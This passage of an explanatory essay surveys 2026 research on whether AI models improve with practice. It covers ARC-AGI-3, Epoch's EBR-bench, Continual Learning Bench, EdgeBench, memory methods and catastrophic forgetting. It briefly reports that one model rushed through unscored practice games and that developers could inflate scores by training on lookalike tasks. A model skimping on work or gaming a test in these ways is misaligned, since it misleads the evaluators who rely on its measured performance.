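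McDonald's complaint still holds in a narrower form. ARC Prize's harnesses preserve notes or reasoning within a game, but the test does not measure whether a model that has finished fifty games is any better at the next one. A model can learn very quickly within a game but may still forget everything before the next.

### What a perfect score leaves open

ARC Prize said from the start that a system could get a perfect score without being AGI, and repeated this when Astra nearly achieved one. The games have a narrow format, fixed goals and deterministic rules, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. An office manager learning how the landlord behaves has none of these advantages. The landlord may answer one text message and ignore the next, and nobody tells the manager when she has succeeded.

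In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked how robust the new ability is. He has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he was delighted that Astra builds them. But he expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks and to do best where a computer can check the answer. ARC-AGI-3 is such a favourable setting, since the game signals when a level is complete.

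Another possibility is that developers trained their models on games like these. The foundation's report describes how a company could do this by generating many lookalike games. The private games make this harder because their designers gave them mechanics that overlap little with those of the public games. Still, we can't tell from scores alone how much of the rise between March and November came from such practice and how much from a better general ability to learn. ARC Prize regards Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation.

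Chollet's position has changed with the results, but his definition of the goal hasn't. The summary of his 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, says that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization" and that the field needed tests of how efficiently systems explore and acquire skills. The *ARC-AGI-3* report, which lists Chollet as the benchmark's designer, credits later progress to models that reason while they work on a problem, and adds that models that don't still perform poorly even on the 2019 puzzles. By September, in an announcement that Chollet reviewed, ARC Prize accepted that Astra had met the standard it set with ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize still defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in early 2027, will look for the ability to create new ideas.

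### Whether the scores predict anything else

Dhar and colleagues object that ARC scores are a poor guide to what people want from a model. They plotted several models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 against their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, and found that the model with the lower ARC score often had the higher rating. ARC scores also did not match performance on practical tasks such as answering questions and picking out names from a text. The researchers conclude that developers who aim for high scores on intelligence tests may end up with less useful models.

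ARC-AGI-3 and LMArena measure different things. A model can win a vote on LMArena with what it knew before the conversation began, while ARC-AGI-3 is designed to make such knowledge useless. Running both tests is useful mainly because their scores can differ. An October 2026 EconoTimes article on Astra's two scores similarly distinguishes ARC-AGI-3 from the economically valuable work in OpenAI's charter. The ARC score can't show whether Astra meets the charter's definition of AGI, and OpenAI's announcement of Astra gave no result for GDPval, a test of such work across 44 occupations.

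However, ARC Prize claims that its tests have predictive power. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* report, ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark in late 2024 to pinpoint the arrival of models that could reason through new problems, an ability that soon made AI coding tools useful. This is compatible with Dhar and colleagues' plots, since a test can detect a new ability when it first appears and still be bad at ranking the models that have it. But the claim rests on one episode, and ARC Prize identified its importance afterwards.

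Dhar and colleagues have the better case when it comes to choosing a model today. Several models now score between 97% and 100% with their developers' own tools, so these scores barely distinguish them. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that users were already complaining of faults in GPT-6.2 Astra the day after its perfect score. The standard scores differ more, but nobody has shown that a model with 81% would learn a firm's procedures faster than one with 50%. To find out, someone would have to give both models the same unfamiliar job and compare how quickly they improved. Neither votes on single answers nor Dhar and colleagues' other tasks measure that.

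## Testing whether AI improves with practice

Researchers published several tests of this kind in 2026. Two early results seemed to contradict each other, but they can both be right because the two groups gave their models different kinds of practice and counted different things as learning. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), published on July 1, reported that leading models did not improve over 30 attempts at the same game. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), published the next day, suggested that each season's models learn about twice as fast as the previous season's.

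### Gain

Another of Epoch's tests shows why rising scores are weak evidence of learning. According to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page summarising that researcher's reports, frontier models went within months from barely winning the computer game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of games at its easiest setting. But these were successive models, each with new training, so the scores don't show that any one of them got better at the game by playing it.

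Comparing one model's early and late scores is better, but it can still mislead if some tasks are harder than others. The designers of *Continual Learning Bench*, a test released in June 2026, deal with this by comparing each system with a copy of itself that has no memory. The "stateful" version keeps its experience from one task to the next, while the "stateless" version starts afresh each time. The gain on task *t* is the difference between their rewards, or scores:

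*g_t* = *r_t*(stateful) − *r_t*(stateless)

Suppose a system answers five questions about a company's database, and each question is harder than the one before. The scores below are invented.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stateful | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Stateless | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Gain | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

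The system learned enough about the database to keep up as the questions got harder. By the fifth question, its score was three times what it would have been without that experience. From the first row alone, it would seem to have learned nothing.

A system that already scores 0.9 without memory can gain at most 0.1, so it helps to also report gain as a share of the headroom, which is the distance from the stateless score to the maximum:

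normalised gain = average *g_t* / (maximum score − average *r_t*(stateless))

For the system in the table, the normalised gain is 0.2 / (1 − 0.4), or about 33%. A second system that went from 0.9 to 0.95 would have a smaller gain, 0.05, but a larger normalised gain, 50%. However, normalising also magnifies the effect of chance when the first score is close to the maximum. If the second system's final score were 0.02 higher by chance, its normalised gain would rise from 50% to 70%.

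Gain can also be negative if a system learns the wrong lesson from one task and applies it to the next. A system with high gain may still do a job worse than one that was good at it from the start.

### Thirty games without improvement

Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, wanted a task that models would start out weak at but could plausibly improve on. It chose Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is fairly obscure, so models were unlikely to know good strategies from their training, and it consists almost entirely of cards, so a model that reads images badly can still play it. Epoch's test, EBR-bench, covers the first five days of a campaign that normally lasts 20 to 25. The test has 21 objectives, a mix of missions, rewards and notable events, and one playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours.

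Each model got the rulebook, a database of the cards and a map. In the July tests it then played the same five days either 10 or 30 times, knowing that only the last fifth of its playthroughs would count. Epoch encouraged the models to take notes. A run is far too long for the context, so the harness compacts the history several times during each playthrough, and a model can be sure of keeping a specific fact only if it has written it down.

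Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played about as well at the end of 30 playthroughs as at the start. They stayed far below the 20 objectives that an experienced human player reached. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 only because they started from a higher score.

Most of the models' trouble came from a rule called fatigue. In Earthborne Rangers, an attack removes cards from the player's deck instead of reducing health as it does in most games, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert who deals with threats early takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds out of a day. Random play takes 3.5 and gets 5.3 rounds. These figures fit a 24-card deck that loses one card per round anyway, plus one for each point of fatigue, since 24/1.6 = 15 and 24/4.5 = 5.3. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 fatigue per round and got 7.7 rounds, about half as many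 as the expert had to pursue objectives.

The models also experimented very little. Players build their deck before each playthrough, and Epoch estimates that the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. Even a coarse count gives 32 types of deck. In a 30-game run, a model can try them out in 24 practice games that don't count towards its final score, yet models used their most-used type in at least half of their practice games and sometimes in all of them. Newer models experimented less, if anything. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro rushed through playthroughs 21 to 24, ending each day as fast as it could to get to the games that counted.

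A model can't take useful notes on a strategy it never tries. To test whether the models could use a good strategy without having to discover it, Epoch gave them a guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of. They achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, which suggests that they were also bad at acting on good advice, though the small gain was partly due to the guide. Epoch later wrote a more specific guide, with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions, which raised scores by more.

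Epoch AI concluded that AI systems were still fairly limited by what their training had covered. It warned that someone might find a simple way to get better results, though a few informal trials with code execution and with the coding tools Claude Code and Codex had not produced significant improvement.

### How much people improve

In July Epoch had only one experienced player's recollections to compare the models with, so it ran a study of human players that summer. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that Epoch recruited 15 people with varying experience of the game from its researchers' personal and professional networks. It paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a 25% bonus for reaching 10 objectives and another 25% for reaching 15. Two people dropped out early. The rest played on a private website with much the same text and information that the models got.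 Each had ten playthroughs, of which the last two counted, but they could finish sooner if they named their two scored games in advance. The best player achieved all 21 objectives.

This group shows that people can reach a perfect score with roughly the practice and information that the models had, but it is too small and unusual for estimating how quickly a typical person learns the game.

Another 2026 experiment compared how people and AI agents change with practice. *Guo ら* (Fukai, 2026), a Japanese summary of the research, describes how Yingying Guo and four colleagues had 32 students each play one of three competitive games repeatedly, for 709 games in all. They also tested four kinds of "self-evolving" AI agent, which are meant to revise their own methods after each attempt. The researchers looked at how players chose their moves rather than how often they won. Over about ten games,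 most students went from taking the largest immediate benefit to planning ahead. On the measures chosen for each game, 11 of 12 students improved at the first, 10 of 11 at the second and 8 of 9 at the third.

The AI agents' improvements did not last long. Guo and colleagues concluded that the agents reflected on their play but failed to turn those reflections into reusable changes in behaviour. Epoch's models similarly made limited use of the good advice they were given.

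### EBR-bench from July to October

At the end of July, Epoch began to measure directly how much models improve with practice. It gave each model a normal run of ten playthroughs and a short run of two, in which the model was told to score as highly as possible from the start. Each run's score was the better of its last two playthroughs. A model's learning score is its score on the normal run minus its score on the short run, measured in objectives.

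This comparison can miss very fast learning. Suppose a model achieves 4 objectives in its first game and 10 in every game after that. Its best score is 10 in both the short run and the long run, so its learning score is zero, even though its performance more than doubled after one game. A model with a learning score of zero gained nothing from the eight extra games, but it may still have learned from the earlier ones.

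The July models had learning scores that were negative or indistinguishable from zero. But in September, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let it avoid much of the game's difficulty, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Earlier models had played the card, but none had worked out how powerful it was. Epoch's best human player had also relied on it.

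Epoch then banned the card because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game, and whether a model finds "one weird trick" is weak evidence of how well it learned everything else. There is a good case against the ban, since noticing something that every earlier model had overlooked is a real discovery. But Astra's perfect scores don't show when it made that discovery. It had access to the card database from the beginning, so it could have seen the card's potential by reading the text before its first game. Even under the ban, frontier models now do better on average than the median person in Epoch's study and occasionally match the best.

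By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was achieving five more objectives after ten playthroughs than after two, a gain of nearly a quarter of all the objectives. Other frontier models were gaining two or three. But Opus 5.5's result came from "one experimental setting", which Epoch doesn't identify, and the setting could matter a great deal. Besides its standard test, Epoch runs a version with the card allowed and one where a lead agent can send up to four subagents to play at the same time. If Opus 5.5 made its gain with the card allowed, much of it could have come from finding the same trick as Astra.

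The latest results are stronger still. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Opus 5.5 isn't among them, which is another reason not to overstate the importance of its five objectives.

Epoch AI cannot erase a person's memory and start again, so it measures human learning by subtracting a player's best score in the first two games from their best in the final two. Players knew that the early games didn't count, so they may have tried less hard in them, which would exaggerate their improvement. The short runs for models avoid this problem because models are told to do their best from the start. If this bias matters, AI is closer to human learning than the learning scores suggest. However, Epoch AI found no sign of it in the game records,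 where people seemed to be trying from the start.

### Did the test hold models back?

Generality Labs, which Epoch hired to audit EBR-bench in July, thought the test might make models look worse at learning than they were. It praised EBR-bench as a game benchmark but said that, as a test of continual learning, the benchmark "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning that the setup didn't bring out what the models could do.

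The auditors were mainly concerned about memory. A model could learn only through its notes and the summaries from compaction, and its notes were often bad. Models left contradictions uncorrected and filled their notes with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. The auditors wanted Epoch to make models reorganise their notes regularly, warn them before each compaction, and time compactions to avoid interrupting games. They also asked for more playthroughs and a single compaction method for every model.

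Epoch's own figures support the auditors. In August, Epoch compared compacting the history at 250,000 tokens with waiting until the context was about 90% full.

| Model | Effect of compacting earlier, in percentage points | In objectives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 | −2.5 |

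For GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, this harness setting changed the final score by about as much as practice did for most of the frontier models in October. It also moved the two models' scores in opposite directions, so no single setting would have been fair to both. Epoch now compacts at 250,000 tokens for every model except the Fable series.

Epoch tried longer runs of 18 playthroughs but dropped them in September because the extra games cost a lot and had little effect. It declined most of the other suggestions, arguing that it wants to measure, among other things, how well a model keeps its own notes in order and copes with compaction. This is reasonable for predicting how a model will perform when a customer uses it without special preparation, but less so for testing what the model could learn. Epoch accepts that EBR-bench probably doesn't measure the upper limit.

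The July result was therefore partly due to failures of the models, which explored too little and made poor use of good advice. The models also had to rely on a form of memory that they managed badly, and a better harness might have helped with that. But an easier setup can't explain all the later gains, because Epoch rejected most of the changes that would have made the setup easier. Epoch reports that more capable models take better notes and have higher learning scores.

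### Continual Learning Bench

EBR-bench repeats one game, so a model could do well on it by memorising what works in that game. *Continual Learning Bench* instead gives a system a sequence of different tasks that share some hidden structure. It has six sequences, covering software engineering, signal processing, forecasting disease outbreaks, querying databases, predicting demand and playing strategic games, and experts in each field checked the tasks. In software engineering the hidden structure is how the code is organised, and in a game it might be an opponent's strategy. A system can work out this structure only by remembering earlier tasks. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley who presented the benchmark in a talk published by Snorkel AI (2026), wants to know whether any of the first nine problems help a system solve the tenth.

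The help was modest at launch. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page gives results for 12 systems on 301 tasks, or about 50 per sequence. The three systems with the highest average reward were:

| System | Average reward | Average gain | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, in-context learning | 0.196 | 0.241 | $30.43 |
| GPT-5.4, in-context learning | 0.189 | 0.189 | $18.39 |
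| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 0.185 | 0.241 | $38.60 |

So the best systems closed about a quarter of the gap between their stateless score and the maximum. Two systems have a gain larger than their reward, so the reward and gain columns evidently use different scales, and subtracting gain from reward does not give the stateless score. All of these models came out well before Fable 5.2, and the figures don't measure how much it would gain.

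The second and third rows show why both numbers are worth reporting. GPT-5.4 earned slightly more reward than Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and cost less than half as much, but it gained less from experience. The case for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code is stronger when there are more related tasks, although sequences of 50 tasks are too short to show whether its advantage would keep growing.

The most surprising result was that simple methods of remembering did best. Plain in-context learning just keeps the system's history in the context, while dedicated memory systems choose what to save and when to bring it back, which would seem to suit them better to a long sequence of tasks. According to a summary in *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement*, plain in-context learning took three of the top five places for gain, led by Sonnet 4.6 at 25.4%. A memory system called ACE came tenth, with a gain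 of 8.6%, and cost more to run than any other system.

One likely reason is that a memory system must select what to save before it is clear which details will matter. Suppose a database lists some customers twice, and this causes an error on a system's third query. If the system's notes record only the answer to that query, it will make the same mistake on the thirtieth. A system with the whole third query still in its context could still detect the duplicates. This advantage would shrink or disappear once the history no longer fitted in the context, so the result doesn't show that plain in-context learning would outperform memory systems over months of work.

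Keeping the history is not enough either. Agents tested on the benchmark often overfit to what they had just seen. They also failed to reuse knowledge they already had, and the dedicated memory systems did not fix either problem.

### EdgeBench

ByteDance's researchers thought earlier benchmarks gave agents too little time to learn and too little useful feedback. Their benchmark, EdgeBench, has 134 tasks in six broad families, designed to resemble real work. An agent works continuously on each task for at least 12 hours, and on some for more than 72. It gets feedback as it works, so it can see how well an attempt did and try again. ByteDance has released 51 of the tasks.

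ByteDance Seed found that overall performance closely followed a log-sigmoid curve as agents spent more time on the tasks. The term usually means a curve that forms an S when plotted on a logarithmic time axis, where each doubling of time takes up the same width. One example is score = *t* / (*t* + 4), where *t* is the number of hours worked.

| Hours | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
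| Score | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| Score of a model that learns twice as fast | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% | 94% |

In the middle of the curve, each doubling of the time adds about 17 points. Doubling adds less towards the end, where going from 16 hours to 32 adds only 9. A model that learns twice as fast has the same curve shifted one column to the left.

ByteDance also reports that learning speed has doubled about every three months across generations of frontier models. If this refers to the time needed to reach a given score, a score that took one model 12 hours would take a model from three months later six hours, and one from a year later 45 minutes. That would be remarkably fast progress, but it comes from training better models. It doesn't mean that any one model learns faster as it gains experience.

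The curve fits the data almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, where 1 would be an exact fit. But it describes an average over many tasks, and progress on a single task may look different. For example, an agent could solve five tasks suddenly, one each after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, with no visible progress on any of them beforehand. Its average score would still rise by 20 points with every doubling of the time.

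A rising curve can also appear without any learning. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, remembers nothing between attempts, and stops when it succeeds. The chance that it has solved the problem is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, after ten attempts and 88% after twenty. A developer who only wants the problem solved may not care whether the agent learned. But the agent will start the next problem with the same 10% chance, no matter how many it has solved. Comparing it with a stateless copy would reveal the lack of learning, because the two would do equally well.

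### Why the tests can disagree

An agent that tries many solutions and keeps the best would therefore produce a rising curve that looks like learning, but show no gain on *Continual Learning Bench*. It might do badly on EBR-bench too, where the game resets before every playthrough and the agent can carry over only its notes and summaries. In tasks like EdgeBench's, the work itself serves as a kind of memory, because an agent that has spent six hours improving a piece of software still has the improved software, even if it has forgotten how it got there.

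The feedback also differs in quality. If a program runs slower after an agent changes it, the agent can tell which change was responsible and reverse it. In Earthborne Rangers, a poor score after five days might come from the deck, careless play on the second day or bad luck with the cards. The models also have to discover what the 21 objectives are. Learning from such results takes deliberate experiments, such as changing only the deck and playing several times, which the July models rarely attempted. ARC Prize's games are easier to learn from because they respond to each move in a fixed way and signal when a level is complete.

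A model's familiarity with the task probably matters too. Epoch picked an obscure game so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew. EdgeBench's tasks are meant to resemble real work, much of which is well represented in training data, so fast progress on them doesn't guarantee fast progress in a field the model knows little about. Amodei's argument about learning on the job has the same limit.

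Two tests with the same tasks and feedback can rank models' learning differently if they score the attempts differently. *introducing leapbench*, a post by the data company Pareto, describes a test that measures the area under a model's best-so-far curve, which plots the highest score the model has reached by each attempt. Suppose one model's best score runs 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 over four attempts, and another's runs 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.81. The second model has a slightly higher final score, but the first has a higher average, 0.65 against 0.50, because it improved sooner.

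Across 45 biology tasks, ranking models by the whole learning curve instead of the final result changed which model came first 53% of the time. The two winners often finished within 1% of each other, but the winner on the whole curve typically got there in 7 rounds, while the other took 15. A laboratory that can run only ten rounds of experiments would do better with the faster model, even if the other eventually scored slightly higher.

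## How a released model can keep learning

A system that improves with practice has to keep something from each attempt. It can store text or programs outside the weights and read or run them later, or its developers can train what it has learned into the weights. The table lists the methods roughly in order of how much they change the system. The first four leave the weights fixed, and the last four change them.

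| Method | What lasts | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The history itself | Rereading the history | The context fills up |
| Self-written notes | Whatever the model wrote down | Writing and tidying notes | Notes omit or distort things |
| Retrieved memory | A large store of short records | Storage and search | Search misses a record or returns an old one |
| Self-written tools | Programs | Writing and testing code | The next task needs a different program |
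| Test-time training | Usually nothing after the current input | Extra training for every input | The model has to relearn each time |
| Fine-tuning | New weights | Training runs and worked examples | New training overwrites old skills |
| Self-distillation | New weights | Training runs, plus a copy of the model to act as teacher | Outdated beliefs persist |
| Online reinforcement learning | New weights | Many attempts, and a way to score them | Misleading scores teach the wrong lesson |

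### Learning with fixed weights

In-context learning keeps everything until the context fills up, and it beat more elaborate memory systems on *Continual Learning Bench*, whose results Snorkel AI published. The benchmark also tested two designs that keep less. In one, the model updates a notepad every turn and rereads it before the next. The other uses Mem0, a program that extracts short memories from each step and fetches the ten most relevant for the next.

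Agents were learning from notes well before 2026. *CLIN* (2023) describes an agent from the Allen Institute for AI that practised simulated science tasks, such as growing a plant, and kept a written memory between trials. On repeated tasks it beat Reflexion, an earlier agent that also writes notes about its attempts, by 23 points. The memory also raised the agent's first score by 4 points in new environments and by 13 on new tasks. Further practice added another 17 points in the new environments and 7 on the new tasks.

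*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that a model can also spoil its notes by repeatedly rewriting them. In one experiment, a model received correct solutions to several known kinds of task and had to turn them into general lessons, either all at once or in batches. Since the solutions were correct, any mistake in the lessons came from the model's summarising. For example, a model might learn that one landlord answers only texts and another answers only emails, then merge the two notes into "landlords prefer written messages". The merged note is true, but the model can no longer tell from it how to reach either landlord.

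Retrieval avoids some of this by keeping separate records, but then the system has to find the right one. If a store contains twelve notes with the landlord's old phone number and one with the new number, the ten notes that best match a question may all have the old one. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested memory systems with three language models on 40 tasks, each made up of subtasks that depended on one another. One of them, Mem0, reliably helped on the first and third subtasks, and there was weaker evidence that it helped on the fifth. Systems retrieved more material as they moved through the subtasks, but the amount did not explain when memory helped. The gain on the first subtask can't have come from remembering earlier subtasks, because there weren't any.

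The order of tasks also matters. *LifeMem* (2026) describes a memory system that scored 44.1 with one model when similar tasks were grouped together, but 39.6 when the same tasks came in random order. Holding back up to five examples of each kind of task and storing them as a batch recovered 45% of the difference.

The last fixed-weight method is to have the model write its own tools. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) includes Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft and saved programs for things it had learned to do. A model doing office work could likewise write a script that converts a supplier's invoices into the firm's format, then run it every month without working out the steps again. The script would take little compute and give consistent results until the supplier changed the invoice layout.

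Stored code may be more useful than written notes when tasks share parts. *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing* (2026) found that an agent with a bank of code and one with written notes performed similarly on average, but the code was more useful later on, for demanding characters built from recurring parts. The agent also benefited from a breakdown of each character when the researchers supplied one, but its own memory never produced anything as helpful. Similarly, Epoch's board-game players rarely discovered good strategies for themselves.

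### Keeping old knowledge while adding new

A memory system can look useless if the test contains nothing worth remembering. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) designed sequences of tasks so that later tasks can reuse earlier work. This is like asking an office worker for a list of suppliers on Monday and, on Thursday, for a report that needs the list. They compared these sequences with ordinary ones, in which one task may not help with another. They also built MemProbe, a memory system that stores past interactions, general insights and reusable skills, and filters out experiences that seem unreliable.

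The tasks covered coding, research and reasoning. Ordinary sequences showed little difference between memory designs, while controlled sequences showed more clearly which designs took in new material well. On ordinary sequences and held-out tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made performance worse. A firm whose jobs have little in common shouldn't expect the gains that a memory system shows when reuse is guaranteed.

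Shu and colleagues conclude that memory designs need a better balance between plasticity, the ability to take in new information, and stability, the ability to keep and reuse old information. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that storing knowledge outside the weights only moves this trade-off. A system that saves everything records the landlord's new number at once, but its store fills with duplicates and contradictions. Saving a fact only after seeing it three times keeps the store tidy, but the system then keeps calling the old number for longer.

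One remedy is to check that each change hasn't broken anything. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, a technical report from the company RELAI, Wenxiao Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that automatically improve an agent over a series of tasks. The improvements built on one another only when the process checked that the agent hadn't become worse at earlier tasks. But if an agent retests everything it has learned after each new task, the total number of tests grows quadratically. McDonald worried about this kind of growth, though the agent could avoid it by retesting only a sample.

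### Do notes count as adaptation?

Probably none of these methods would satisfy McDonald, because they leave the model's foundations unchanged. Sutton agrees. When an interviewer on Sequoia Capital's podcast suggested that chatbots already learn by remembering things about her, he replied, "Their weights never change." On the alternative, functional view, any lasting improvement from experience counts as learning. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a comparison of methods led by researchers at Berkeley, defines continual learning as increasing competence as the world changes, and allows the system to change its weights, instructions or external memory.

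The functional view fits the ordinary meaning of adaptation better. An office manager who plans around her landlord's habits using notes she wrote in a notebook has still adapted to the landlord. Changing the weights doesn't guarantee lasting adaptation either, since many forms of test-time training discard the change after the current input.

Storing a fact is still different from knowing it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which tests whether a system has absorbed new information. The system has to update old beliefs, combine new facts with existing knowledge, recognise gaps in its knowledge and bring up facts that are only implicitly relevant. Suppose a model has a note that the landlord is away in August. It will probably find the note if someone asks when the landlord is free, but it may not check when asked to schedule a boiler replacement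 that needs the landlord's permission. A person who knew the landlord would be away would be more likely to make the connection.

This gives McDonald's demand some practical meaning, but it doesn't show that changing the weights would meet that demand, because a model can also memorise a fact in its weights and fail to apply it. The better test is whether the system uses the fact when it should.

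Javed's argument for changing the weights is stronger, and concerns skills rather than facts. Some people lose the internal sense of where their limbs are, and at first they can't walk. Over two or three years, they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. A note reminding them to watch their feet would not teach them to walk. Javed accepts that some learning can stay in the context, but thinks a system also has to be able to replace something it has relied on for 20 years. Notes may be enough for office procedures, but probably not for a robot with a damaged joint.

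### Four ways to change the weights

Fine-tuning continues a model's training with new examples. To teach a model a firm's invoice codes, a developer would train it on invoices that the accountant had already coded. The codes then take up no space in the context, but someone has to supply the correct answers, pay for the training and check the new version.

Self-distillation trains a model to match a teacher that is another copy of the same model. In the original version of a method called SDFT, the teacher has a worked example in its context and the student does not. Suppose an invoice could be coded as travel or training. After reading the example, the teacher gives training a probability of 80% and travel 20%. The student sees only the invoice, and the training program adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities are close to the teacher's. The student learns to do without the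 example what the model could already do with it. Because the teacher is so similar to the student, this usually disturbs the rest of the student's knowledge less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

Online reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts. In a common version called GRPO, the model might answer a question eight times and receive 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program then compares each reward with the average for the group:

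advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation

If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answers get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. GRPO can therefore make an answer more likely if the model already gives it sometimes, but it has trouble teaching a fact that the model never guesses, such as the name of a newly elected mayor.

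In test-time training, the model adjusts some of its weights while it works on a particular input. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a version called qTTT, which takes 32 small training steps on 128-token passages from the prompt before the model answers. The passages need no labels because the text itself supplies the training signal. This may help with a long document, but if the model resets its weights afterwards, it will have to learn the document again the next time it is used.

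Some commercial products already update their models' weights from use. An interviewer on Sequoia Capital's podcast cited Cursor, a coding tool whose autocomplete model learns from what users do, and Javed agreed that this is continual learning. As Javed understands it, Cursor collects data from thousands or even millions of users, then makes one update to the model they all share. Javed would prefer to teach a private copy something specific without competing with 100,000 other people over what the model learns. Private copies would fit McDonald's hopes better, but the company offering them would have to train, store and test a separate version for every customer.

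### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a private copy on a new task could still badly damage its performance on earlier ones. Researchers noticed this problem in the early days of neural networks, as *What are the real problems of continual learning?* recounts, and they call it catastrophic forgetting or catastrophic interference.

A network with only two weights is enough to show it. Suppose the network decides whether to charge tax on an invoice, and an output of 1 means yes and 0 means no. Its first input is 1 for every invoice. Its second is 1 only for overseas invoices. The output is:

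output = *w*₁ × (invoice) + *w*₂ × (overseas)

The firm charges tax on domestic invoices but not on overseas ones. The network first trains on domestic invoices until it gets them right, then on overseas invoices alone, and then does both again.

| Stage | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Domestic (should be 1) | Overseas (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After domestic training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
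| After overseas training | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After more domestic training | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After more overseas training | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

After the first round of overseas training, the network no longer gives a clear answer on whether to charge tax on a domestic invoice. Both weights contributed to the wrong answer of 1 on overseas invoices, so training lowered both equally, but domestic invoices also depend on *w*₁. The network could represent both rules, since *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = −1 would get everything right. It forgot the domestic rule because overseas training included no domestic invoices, so nothing in the training data kept *w*₁ from changing.

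The table also suggests a remedy. The network's error halves each time it returns to the earlier task, so alternating between the tasks enough times brings the weights as close to 1 and −1 as desired. Researchers call this replay, and it usually means mixing stored examples of old tasks into the new training. A researcher explains the drawback in Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Challenging AI to Learn Better*. The system has to store something about every task it has learned, and it isn't clear what to store.

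Another solution is to protect the weights that matter for earlier tasks. If the developer freezes *w*₁ at 1 after the domestic training, overseas training can change only *w*₂, which goes to −1. The network then gets both answers right without needing any old examples. But if the government later abolishes tax on domestic invoices, the network can't learn that unless the developer unfreezes *w*₁. Freezing *w*₁ therefore makes the network more stable but less plastic.

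Combining several remedies can greatly slow forgetting. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) measures a memory's half-life, the number of later tasks a model learns before its average accuracy on an earlier task falls below half its original level.

| Method | Symbol-QA | LLM-QA | Real-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 task | 1 task | 2 tasks |
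| Best single remedy | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Best combination | 19 | 32 | 44 |

Going from 1 task to 32 is a large improvement, but even with the best combinations, accuracy kept falling as memories got older. An agent that learned one new task every working day would reach a half-life of 44 tasks in about nine weeks.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose its ability to learn, as Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Nature, 2024). They trained networks to distinguish two kinds of object in photographs, then another two, and so on for thousands of pairs. The later pairs were no harder, but in a 2023 preprint of the work, accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler linear network.

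In such a network, some of the units, the small calculators that make up each layer, get stuck at an output of zero and stop contributing. Other units become near-duplicates, and the weights grow large, which makes them slow to change. A new network has none of these problems because its small, random weights make its units varied and responsive.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps restoring a little of that initial randomness. Ordinary backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to an error, so that training can adjust it. Continual backpropagation adds three steps.

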